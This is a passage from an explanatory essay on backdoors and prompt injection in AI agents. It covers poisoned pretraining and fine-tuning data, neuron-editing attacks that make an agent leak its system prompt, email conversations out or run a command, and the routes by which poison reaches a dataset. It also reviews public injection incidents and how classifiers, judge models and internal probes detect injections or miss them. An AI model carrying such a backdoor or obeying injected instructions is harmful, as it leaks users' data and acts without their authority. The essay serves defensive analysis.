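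Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate rose with model size in every configuration they tried. But they tested only three sizes, the largest with 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence for that forecast. Their experiment does show that clean training after pretraining does not reliably remove this kind of backdoor.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

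Fine-tuning data may also come from outsiders, such as contractors or the compilers of public collections. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service.

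*MetaBackdoor* shows that the length of an input can be enough to activate a fine-tuned backdoor. Attention, the core operation of a modern language model, cannot by itself distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so designers add information about each token's position. The model can also use this information to detect how long its input is, and training can link a behaviour to that length.

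Wen and colleagues confirmed that the signal came from these positions. They took news articles well under the trigger length and left the text alone, but changed the position numbers so that neighbouring tokens appeared further apart. Doubling the spacing raised the share of articles that received the attacker's label from 24.2 to 81.7 percent, and tripling it raised the share to 100 percent.

On the news-sorting task, about 90 poisoned examples produced an average success rate of 91.43 percent, and the rate approached 100 percent when about 5 percent of the training data was poisoned. An unaltered model would have given the attacker's label about 25 percent of the time, since there were four topics. Accuracy on articles of other lengths hardly changed, and in one of the models it fell from 91.68 to 91.01 percent.

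The 90-example figure applies only to mislabelling news, which does limited harm, but the same trigger also worked with more harmful behaviour. Wen and colleagues trained a model to reveal its system prompt when the input was long enough. The poisoned examples used ten different system prompts, but the model also revealed prompts that were not in its training examples, including strings of random characters. It had learned to copy whatever text was in the system prompt's position, so it would reveal even confidential instructions that a company wrote after acquiring it.

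In a third experiment, the payload was a command to email the conversation to an outside address. The model produced it in 1 percent of trials when the conversation was under 500 tokens. It produced the command correctly in 37 percent of trials between 500 and 700 tokens, and in 75 percent above 700. The longest group had only 32 trials, and the researchers checked just the first 30 tokens of the copied conversation. The backdoor activated without anyone typing a trigger. If the office manager's assistant had a backdoor like this, it might work normally until she asked enough follow-up questions in one sitting.

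Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the prompt-leaking model on clean examples of an unrelated task, sorting news. It performed that task about as well as a model with no backdoor, but it still leaked its system prompt about 40 percent of the time when the input was long enough. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* concludes that companies can't rely on their own clean data to remove a backdoor. The experiment tested only one unrelated task, and more training or more relevant data might work better. Still, the result gives firms reason not to assume that fine-tuning a downloaded model on their own files has made it safe.

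### Editing a finished checkpoint

An attacker who can change the checkpoint doesn't need anyone to train on his data. Researchers have shown that editing a few weights can change the factual claims in a model's output. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model to output a chosen falsehood, uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

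Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) applied the idea to agents. Their paper, *Lazare, veni foras*, describes an attack called Lazarus that edits fewer than ten of a model's neurons. They credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with coming up with the attack's core idea in February 2026.

A neuron in this sense is a small unit within a layer. In outline, the part of the layer that Lazarus edits computes

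$$\sum_{n} a_n(h)\, w_n,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal representation of the context so far, $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it, and $w_n$ is what that neuron adds to the result when it responds. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that the model's predictions on ordinary text barely change if someone switches them off. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that they stay quiet on ordinary text but respond when the trigger is in the context. Each one then makes the next token of the payload more likely. As long as $a_n(h)$ is close to zero, the rewritten neurons add almost nothing to the sum, which is why the model otherwise behaves as before.

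A payload therefore needs about one neuron per token. A few neurons can be enough, because a short command can download and run a longer program, as in the pretraining attack by Hu and colleagues.

In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a line of text. Zeng and colleagues edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model built for command-line work. With 23 example sessions to guide the edit, the model predicted the whole payload in at least 98.8 percent of test sessions that contained the trigger. They edited six neurons in Qwen3.6-27B, and the success rate was 51.0 percent with 23 examples and 83.7 percent with 2,393. They saw no payloads in the recorded test sessions without the trigger.

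Most of these figures come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked whether the model would predict each token of the payload in turn. A real agent has to do its own reasoning and then write the command itself. When Zeng and colleagues let the edited 8-billion-parameter model write freely, it still produced the payload in about 99 percent of triggered sessions. For one of the two kinds of trigger, it now also produced the payload in 0.14 percent of untriggered sessions. They report no such test for the larger model.

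Some of the triggers were strings that already occurred in about half of the agents' sessions, such as "django", the name of a web programming toolkit. Sessions about such software differ from others in more than that one word. A simple classifier could identify them better than chance before the word appeared, so the edited neurons may have responded partly to the kind of task. The other trigger was a fixed sentence that the researchers added to selected requests. It worked just as well on the 8-billion-parameter model, which suggests that a string alone can be enough to activate the backdoor.

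Agent programs also expect commands in different formats, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. When Zeng and colleagues tried to make a single edit of the 27-billion-parameter model work across formats, they needed 60 neurons. Success ranged from 26 to 75 percent on two formats included in the training examples and reached 40 percent on a format that was not included. The claim of fewer than ten neurons holds for a short payload in a format the attacker knows in advance.

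The edits reduced the model's performance slightly, if at all. The unedited 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and each edited version completed 37. Each model attempted each task only once, so the difference could be chance. A buyer who compared the scores would have little reason to suspect a backdoor, but the edits leave traces in the weights, which Zeng and colleagues used to build a detector.

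### Kinds of trigger

The choice of trigger determines who has to act for the backdoor to activate.

| Trigger | Example | How it reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Ten unusual punctuation marks in a row (Hu and colleagues) | The attacker places it in something the model reads |
| Ordinary string | A file path containing a company's name (Hu and colleagues) | The victim's own files or request supply it |
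| Several ordinary words together | "OBS" and "Twitch" in a question about live video (*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*) | Users in a certain field type it |
| Length of the input | A conversation that passes a certain number of tokens (Wen and colleagues) | The conversation grows |
| A word combined with length | A code word at the start of a long input (Wen and colleagues) | Someone who knows the word sends it |

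A rare string seldom activates a backdoor by accident and is unlikely to turn up in a buyer's tests. But the attacker has to get it into the model's context, which takes much the same access as a prompt injection. An ordinary string can appear there without the attacker's help, and it can also target a particular victim. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the file-path trigger worked just as well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents, so the model had learned the general pattern and the attacker wouldn't need to know how the victim's folders are arranged.

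Requiring several conditions at once keeps a trigger made of ordinary features from appearing too often. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes triggers of one to five keywords, all of which must appear somewhere in the question. Longer combinations reduced accidental activations. But a model doesn't always learn such combinations cleanly. When Wen and colleagues tied a payload to both a code word and a minimum length, the model initially tended to react to the word alone, which was a much more conspicuous signal than the length. They had to change the mix of training examples to make the payload depend on both conditions.

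### Kinds of payload

Payloads differ in how much the attacker has to decide in advance. The attacker chooses gibberish, a wrong label or a fixed command at training time. A model can also learn to perform an operation on whatever is in its context, such as copying its system prompt or emailing a conversation, which lets the attacker steal information that didn't exist when they planted the backdoor.

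The evidence for pretraining attacks covers only simpler payloads. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and leave open whether poisoned pretraining data could make a model adapt its commands to the machine, or make a coding agent insert a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. The cases of copying and leaking data come from fine-tuning, where the dataset is much smaller and an attacker's examples make up a larger share of it.

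The most flexible backdoors make a model carry out any instruction enclosed by a trigger phrase, in place of the user's request. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, trained this behaviour into models by poisoning 2 percent of a set of 100,000 fine-tuning examples. The enclosed instructions in those examples were harmless, so someone searching the data for malicious requests would have found none. The backdoored models largely kept obeying enclosed instructions even after further training meant to make them resist prompt injection.

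For this attack, the attacker needs access twice, first to poison the model and later to put the trigger and his instruction into its context. He can choose a new goal each time, such as asking the office manager's assistant for contracts one week and payroll records the next.

It could also mislead an investigator. She would find a stranger's email containing an order to forward the files, and she could reasonably conclude that an ordinary prompt injection had fooled a model with no backdoor. She could discover her mistake by giving the same email to a trustworthy copy of the model, if that copy ignored the order, but she would have to suspect the weights before she thought of trying this.

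## Who can carry out each attack

Anyone who knows an office manager's email address can attempt a prompt injection against an assistant that reads her email. To plant a backdoor triggered by a phrase such as "the revised Tuesday agenda", an attacker has to alter the model's training data or weights before her firm installs the model.

The table compares seven kinds of attacker. The first uses prompt injection and the others plant backdoors, although any of them could also send a hostile email. A backdoor attack works only if the trigger reaches the model and the agent has permissions worth abusing, so the last column omits these two conditions. Researchers have measured few of the costs, and most entries for cost and skill are rough judgements.

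| Attacker | Access | Cost | Skill | When he must act | Can he test it? | What else must go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who can get text in front of a model | An email, review, comment or web page | Almost nothing | Low to high, depending on the model | Any time before the model reads the text | Yes, on the same product | The model obeys, and its tools can do harm |
| Web publisher | Pages that a crawler may collect | Low per page, but he may need very many pages | Moderate | Before the crawl, often months before release | Only on small models he trains himself | The pages pass the filters, and the effect survives later training |
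| Data contractor | Examples for fine-tuning | Low | Moderate | Before fine-tuning | On a similar open-weight model | Reviewers miss the examples |
| Uploader of modified checkpoints | His own copy of an open-weight model | Low to moderate | High | Before the victim downloads it | Yes, on the exact weights | Somebody chooses his version |
| Insider with write access | Training data, code or checkpoints | Little money, but a risk of prison | High | During training or before deployment | Often, on internal copies | Colleagues and access logs miss the change |
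| State | Any route above, plus hacking and recruited insiders | High | Very high | Well in advance | Yes, if it obtains the weights | Nobody traces the operation |
| The developer | Everything | Little beyond normal training | Already has it | At any stage, including updates | Yes | Staff keep quiet, and outside testers find nothing |

The uploader can test his attack far better than the web publisher can because he has the finished weights on his own computer. He can try the trigger a thousand times, run the usual benchmarks and upload the model only when he is satisfied with both results. But he then has to persuade somebody to install it, which an attacker who breaks into a firm's own systems doesn't need to do. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could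 provide the write access that Lazarus, the neuron-editing attack, requires.

Matsuoka lists the people who could have planted a backdoor in a downloaded model, including the original developer, anyone who later fine-tuned it or merged it with another model, anyone who compressed its weights for smaller machines, and anyone who took over the service that distributes it.

Most of the data for the later stages of training is private, so Banerjee and Aarne (2026) conclude in *AI Integrity* that an attacker usually needs inside access to poison it. One exception is data from users, since some developers train on the ratings that people give to a model's answers. Banerjee and Aarne expect inside attacks to succeed more often than web poisoning, because an insider can study the filters before writing examples to get past them. Among insiders, a senior executive can override security controls and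 give a business reason for unusual access, while an engineer who works on training every day can make changes without attracting much attention.

### Planting and triggering

A backdoor does no harm until someone has planted it and its trigger has reached the model. The chance of harm is roughly a product:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{planted}) \times P(\text{triggered} \mid \text{planted}) \times P(\text{payload works} \mid \text{triggered}).$$

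As a made-up example, suppose a web publisher has a 5 percent chance of planting his backdoor, the trigger then has a 20 percent chance of reaching the firm he wants to rob, and the payload works 90 percent of the time. His overall chance of success is 0.9 percent. Laboratory success rates usually measure only the last of these three probabilities.

The person who plants a backdoor and the person who supplies its trigger can be different people. A contractor might plant a backdoor triggered by a phrase about the Tuesday agenda, and years later a rival of the firm using the model might learn the phrase and put it in an email. The contractor could also sell the trigger. Matsuoka points out that someone who had no part in planting a backdoor could discover its trigger, so nobody should rely on the trigger staying secret.

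If the trigger is something that occurs in the victim's own work, such as a file path or a long conversation, the attacker needs no access to the victim, but he can't control when the backdoor activates or whom it affects. A secret passphrase gives him that control, but requires a second operation to plant it where the model will read it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an intelligence service that has backdoored a coding model and has its agents inside Western companies slip the passphrase into company files.

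An attacker usually needs to deliver an injection only once. The exception is an injection that leaves a contextual implant, such as a dormant rule in an agent's memory, for a later message to activate. According to Matsuoka's analysis, splitting the attack this way makes each message look less suspicious than a single message containing the whole attack.

### Getting poison into the training data

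In the 250-document experiment, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so the result doesn't support claims that anyone can backdoor a model. In a medical study that AIhub describes, researchers likewise replaced 0.001 percent of a dataset's tokens with misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to repeat harmful claims. An outsider could write 250 documents with little effort but would still need a way to get them into the training data.

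Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. They had probably found the page through a web search and read it in their context, because developers don't retrain their models that fast. If so, the journalist changed the models' input, not their weights.

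Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were among the first to ask how an attacker could reliably get material into a dataset. They found two ways. The first exploited large image collections such as LAION-400M, which list captions and web addresses and leave users to download the pictures. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, so anyone could buy one and serve different pictures to everyone who downloaded the collection afterwards. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought some domains to count the downloads but served no poisoned pictures. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen picture as the attacker intended 60 percent of the time.

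The second way was to edit Wikipedia. Developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and the software that makes the copies goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article just before it was copied. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy would keep the attacker's text. Carlini and colleagues, who made no edits themselves, estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of English articles this way if Wikipedia didn't block his accounts first.

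Some dataset builders have since closed the first route. Six image collections, including LAION-400M, now publish a hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A downloader can compare fingerprints and discard any picture that has changed. This also discards harmless pictures that website owners have resized or re-saved. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Three newer collections that appeared after Carlini and colleagues first published their warning had no hashes. For Wikipedia, Carlini's team proposed copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed recent changes. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, though that doesn't mean it has been fixed.

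Neither remedy helps with the open web, where no trusted original exists to compare a page with. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. They started from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4 percent of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. When they converted the pages to plain text, 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments were still there. Of those, 5.5 percent passed the filters that the developers of the open Olmo models use to remove junk, text in other languages and low-quality writing. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore about

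$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or 0.13 percent. To get 250 poisoned pages through, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated commenting.

Their estimate probably makes the attack look easier than it is. They never posted on a live site, so the figure largely leaves out the effect of moderators and spam filters. Their comments also averaged only 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while each of the 250 documents in the original experiment contained about 1,700 tokens. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need over 8,000 comments in the final data and would have to try to post on more than six million pages. Nobody has tested which number matters for comments this short.

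Real attempts provide a check on these estimates. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of tools that opponents of AI built to disrupt web crawlers. One tool, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code full of deliberate errors. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that people who work in AI development started the project and ask website owners to link to its pages. Another tool, Nepenthes, traps crawlers in an endless maze of machine-generated pages.

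In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three websites that ran such tools, all operated by the tools' developers. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain. Zhang and colleagues also searched the archive for an independent site that served Poison Fountain's output and found no record of it. AI companies' private crawlers may have collected more, but the companies don't publish what their crawlers store.

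A page stored in Common Crawl may still not reach a model's training data, because dataset builders discard much of the archive. Zhang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. Common Crawl had stored 36 Nepenthes pages in the two months they searched, and one of them was in FineWeb, among more than 443 million documents. That fits their estimate that FineWeb's filters let through about 3 percent of such pages.

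Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through three public filtering systems. The most lenient passed 50.8 percent of it and the strictest passed 0.1 percent. The strictest wasn't detecting the errors, though, since it also rejected all but 0.2 percent of genuine technical documentation, which has a similar format. For code, the filters accepted 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub, although about two thirds of the Poison Fountain samples the researchers checked by hand contained errors. Someone would still have to upload the bad code to public repositories first.

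Website owners have also restricted what crawlers can collect. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that over 28 percent of the most important sources in one widely used dataset fully blocked crawlers between 2023 and 2024. That leaves an attacker fewer pages to exploit, but it may make the attacker's pages a larger share of what remains.

### Surviving the rest of training

Poison that reaches the pretraining data can lose most of its effect when the developer fine-tunes the model into an assistant. Graf and colleagues added comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, to the training data of models of five sizes, then measured how often each model preferred the attacker's choice. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1 percent of the training tokens raised that rate by 19.0 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, the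 increase was 2.6 points. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite with their file-path trigger. Its effect lasted through three stages of clean training and was strongest in their largest model. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why their results differ. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger, and later training on ordinary conversations may weaken such a preference more easily than a command that appears only in rare circumstances.

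Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish that the 250-document attack used but preserved about two thirds of false claims written in normal prose. A poisoner therefore can't assume that the easiest demonstrated attack will work on a developer who processes data differently.

Banerjee and Aarne call pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation, which seems right for an outsider. Anyone can publish poisoned text. An organised group that can post it on hundreds of thousands of pages might get enough of it into some model's training data, but a person with a website and 250 documents has no good reason to expect success.

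### Retries and feedback

Prompt injection is much more forgiving of failure. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 0.01$ chance of success, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 299. A 1 percent success rate is therefore no great obstacle if an attempt requires only sending an email.

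However, the attempts have to be independent, and repeated attempts against one target may not be. Suppose one assistant in a hundred always obeys a certain text and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but sending the text to the same assistant a hundred times is no better than sending it once. If the attacker sends it to a hundred assistants chosen at random, his chance of at least one success is again about 63 percent. Against a single target, he has to change the text between attempts, and can use the model's replies to decide how.

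An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to wait for a new model to learn whether the attack worked. If the poison has a 10 percent chance of working on each new model and the developer trains two a year, then by the same formula the attacker needs ten models, or five years, to reach a 65 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker could target several developers at once, but if they use the same archive and similar filters, they will tend to reject the same pages.

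The attacker can test parts of the attack in advance. Common Crawl publishes an index, so he can check whether it stored his pages, and he can run public filters on his own text. He can also try the attack on a small model. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter models in about nine hours each on four servers. But he can't see a company's private filters or its later training, and he can't try his trigger on the real model until its release.

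An injection attacker can also study a finished product, including its defences, before writing his text. A poisoner has to act before the model is trained, so the developer can inspect both the data and the trained model afterwards. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" for this reason. It used this argument to justify publishing the 250-document result, which it expected to help defenders more than attackers. But a person connected with the poisoning project Poison Fountain told The Register that the paper had inspired the project, according to Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*.

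### Injections on the public record

Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated injections against commercial products. One of the best known is EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's mail and files. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and when the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could leak internal data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected.

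People have also used injections outside research. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 academic papers for any AI reviewer to give a favourable verdict. Adding these instructions took almost no skill, and nobody knows how many reviews they influenced. In the same month, an intruder got instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into a released version of Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon said an error in the surrounding code had prevented the instructions from running. The intruder had to exploit a weakness in how Amazon managed its source code, which is harder than sending a message.

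In February 2026, an attack that appears to have begun with a prompt injection reached users of Cline, a coding tool. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that hostile text in the title of a bug report could take over an AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports and expose the credentials for publishing new versions. Days later, somebody published an unauthorised version that installed another program on users' computers. Khan concluded that the attacker had used the weakness he'd found. The rest of the attack relied on stolen credentials and ordinary software.

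Matsuoka reviewed incidents up to August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant rule spread through many agents and a later trigger made them cause widespread damage. He distinguishes laboratory experiments, weaknesses in real systems and confirmed compromises, and warns against combining them, because separate incidents may each show one step of an attack without showing that anyone has carried out the whole sequence.

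### Backdoors on the public record

The best-known demonstration with a public model is PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023. The company had edited GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person to walk on the Moon. It used an account name that left one letter out of "EleutherAI", and then explained publicly what it had done. PoisonGPT was a targeted edit and not a backdoor with a secret trigger, so anyone who asked it about the Moon landing could have noticed the false answer. The demonstration mainly showed how an altered model could reach careless users.

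The closest case to a real backdoor in a major model is an unconfirmed claim about DeepSeek R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained R1 on it, and users could then get around the model's safety training. They present this as a successful attack, but their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming it would require comparing R1 with a copy trained without his text, which only DeepSeek could easily make.

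Poison Fountain is a real and openly hostile campaign. Its output contains general errors but no trigger, so it is sabotage rather than an attempted backdoor. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on the output, and its effect remains unknown.

Attackers do upload malicious files to model-sharing sites. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* says researchers found malware in May 2026 in the most popular trending repository on Hugging Face. But malware in a repository isn't evidence of a backdoor in the model's weights. Microsoft said in November 2026 that it had not seen attackers use Lazarus.

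None of these cases is a confirmed malicious release of a language model with a working, triggered backdoor in its weights.

### What the lack of cases can show

A backdoor's planter designs it to stay hidden, so the lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence than it would be for most attacks. How much weaker depends on the chance $d$ that somebody would have found and reported a malicious backdoor if one existed. If there are no false reports, then hearing of none changes the odds as follows:

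$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times (1 - d).$$

Suppose someone initially puts the probability that such a backdoor exists at 20 percent. If such a backdoor had a 90 percent chance of being discovered, the lack of reports should lower her estimate to about 2 percent. With a 5 percent chance of discovery, her estimate should fall only to about 19 percent.

For injections, $d$ is fairly high, at least for attacks on many people, because the hostile text often stays in a mailbox or on a web page where an investigator can read it. A dormant backdoor leaves no such text and does nothing unusual. Once it activates, files go missing or the agent contacts an unfamiliar server, and the chance of discovery rises, although an investigator may blame an injection instead. The lack of cases is therefore better evidence of how often attackers have used backdoors than of how many they have planted.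 Microsoft's statement about Lazarus also covers only a short period, since the company's researchers devised the technique in February 2026.

An active search for past attacks is better evidence of whether they happened than a lack of reports. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used their expired-domain attack by checking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In a collection of about three million images, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten of the images and found one match, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in a partial check of LAION-400M. They could search this way because they knew what the attack would look like and, for the smaller collection, still had the original pictures to compare.

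## Detecting an injection when it arrives

An injected instruction must be in the model's context to have any effect, so the office manager's firm can save, search and test the stranger's email. This would be much harder with a rule spread across billions of weights. The software around her assistant can look for the attack before the email enters the context, while the model processes it, or after the model proposes an action.

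### Classifiers on incoming text

The check that takes the least computation is a classifier, a small model that gives each text a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the text or stops and asks a person. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found that Prompt Guard 2, a pair of classifiers from Meta, took an average of about 45 milliseconds per text.

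Defenders mostly worry about text from outside the conversation. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77 percent of those hidden in content an agent processes. Much of that content is tool output, such as lists of events and payment confirmations, and looks little like ordinary prose.

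*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 classifiers on tool outputs from two simulated environments for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu produced outputs that were certain to be harmless by running the tool calls that solve each task, with no language model or attacker involved, then repeated the calls with hostile text planted in the data. Liu also tested the classifiers on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and programming answers with attacks inserted.

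In the table, the false-alarm columns use each classifier's standard threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the classifier flags any harmless output in it. The detection columns use a threshold at which the classifier flags 1 percent of the harmless texts in that test.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
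|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The injection classifier PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a tool output that only confirmed a password change. With no attacker present, it would have stopped about 60 percent of the AgentDojo tasks. ProtectAI v2, another classifier, flagged 1.2 percent of ordinary business emails but 30.1 percent of AgentDojo's tool outputs and 66.9 percent of τ-bench's, so testing it on ordinary writing wouldn't have revealed the problem. Formatting caused some of these false alarms. When Liu removed the field labels from a set of AgentDojo outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0 to 6.7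 percent, and it still caught about as many injections.

PIGuard did best on BIPIA because its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA texts. These included the same kinds of email and table as Liu's test, though not the same attacks. Training on the wording of an attack helped much less. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. It caught 52.1 percent of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8 percent of the outputs containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs's training data shared no attack instructions with any of the three tests, as far as Liu could find, but it did include documents and tool outputs with planted instructions.

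Most classifiers also aren't given the user's request, so they can't determine whether the user asked the assistant to follow an instruction in an email. Attacks that use an unrelated but harmless task are especially hard to catch. Of BIPIA's attacks of this kind, PIGuard caught 93 percent, an older version of Prompt Guard caught 39 percent, and nothing else Liu tested caught more than 20 percent.

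### A second model as judge

A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the office manager's request together with the email. The software asks it whether the email tries to make the assistant do something she didn't request. With this extra information, the two judges in Liu's study caught between 54 and 78 percent of injections in the agent environments at a 1 percent false-positive rate. They beat many of the classifiers but not the best.

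The result depends heavily on how the question is worded. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four wordings on about 10,000 harmless and injected texts. One wording caught 11 percent of the injections and wrongly flagged 1.4 percent of the harmless texts, while another caught 93 percent and wrongly flagged 18.9 percent. Liu's question was about actions, and one of the judges caught only 1 percent of the BIPIA attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's question, for example by making it reply in an unreadable encoding.

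Lan and colleagues used a much larger model, GPT-5.5, as their judge. At its default threshold, it caught 83 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 13 percent of harmless texts. With false positives held to 1 percent, it caught only 8.4 percent of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 caught about 1 percent at the same false positive rate, a far smaller share than in Liu's agent environments. About three quarters of the texts in this test came from BIPIA, on which the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 also did poorly in Liu's tests.

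The GPT-5.5 judge took an average of 3.9 seconds per text, including network delays, so running it on everything an agent reads would be slow. A common compromise is to use a fast classifier for the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to the judge. When Lan and colleagues tried this, they had to send more than 91.8 percent of the texts to the judge before the combined system missed no more than 1 percent of attacks, and it then blocked over 40 percent of harmless texts. The classifiers couldn't identify the doubtful cases because they were often confidently wrong. The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the attacks it missed an average attack probability of only 1.1 percent.

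Since 88 percent of the texts in that test were attacks, a firm whose mail is mostly harmless should not expect the same share to need a second check. But the classifiers were confident in their wrong answers, which is a problem for any system that uses the first stage's confidence to decide which texts to check again.

A judge also has to read the hostile text, so an attacker can write it to mislead both the judge and the assistant.

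### Signals inside the model

As the assistant's model processes the email, each layer produces a list of numbers $h$ that represents the context so far. A linear probe turns that list into a score:

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b).$$

The probe's developers fit the numbers $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed $h$. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) note in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* that Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

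Researchers often measure a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless item. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. In the usual test on AgentDojo, the harmless items are other moments in the same attacked conversations, and probes score 0.97 or higher. Kale and Vishwanath showed that this test is too easy. They built a classifier from seven numbers, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output, without using the text or the model's internal state. It scored 0.91 to 0.98 because AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points and make the tool outputs longer.

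For a harder test, Kale and Vishwanath paired each attack with a "clean twin", the same moment in the same task without the injection, and wrote harmless look-alike notices in the attack's formatting. Across six open-weight models, ordinary probes at the default threshold wrongly flagged a median of 80 percent of the clean twins and 98 percent of the look-alikes. Adding such examples to the training data and using a slightly different classifier lowered the rates to 17 and 11 percent in applications the probes had trained on.

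With the threshold set so that a probe flagged 1 percent of normal tool outputs in its training applications, the new probes caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79 percent for ordinary probes. Most of that improvement came from the different classifier, not the added examples. In unfamiliar applications, the new probes caught 82 percent and ordinary probes caught 80 percent. The new training data mainly reduced false alarms.

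A detection method may work better on injections that fail than on those that succeed, or the reverse. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared adapted versions of five methods on two open-weight models, with 2,000 attacks for each. On the Qwen model, PIShield, which looks for the presence of an injection, had an AUROC of 0.90 for failed attacks but only 0.64 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, showed the opposite pattern, with 0.69 for failed attacks and 0.95 for successful ones. Both patterns also appeared on the second model. PIShield is therefore the better choice for collecting evidence of attempted attacks, and Attention Tracker for stopping a hijacked assistant.

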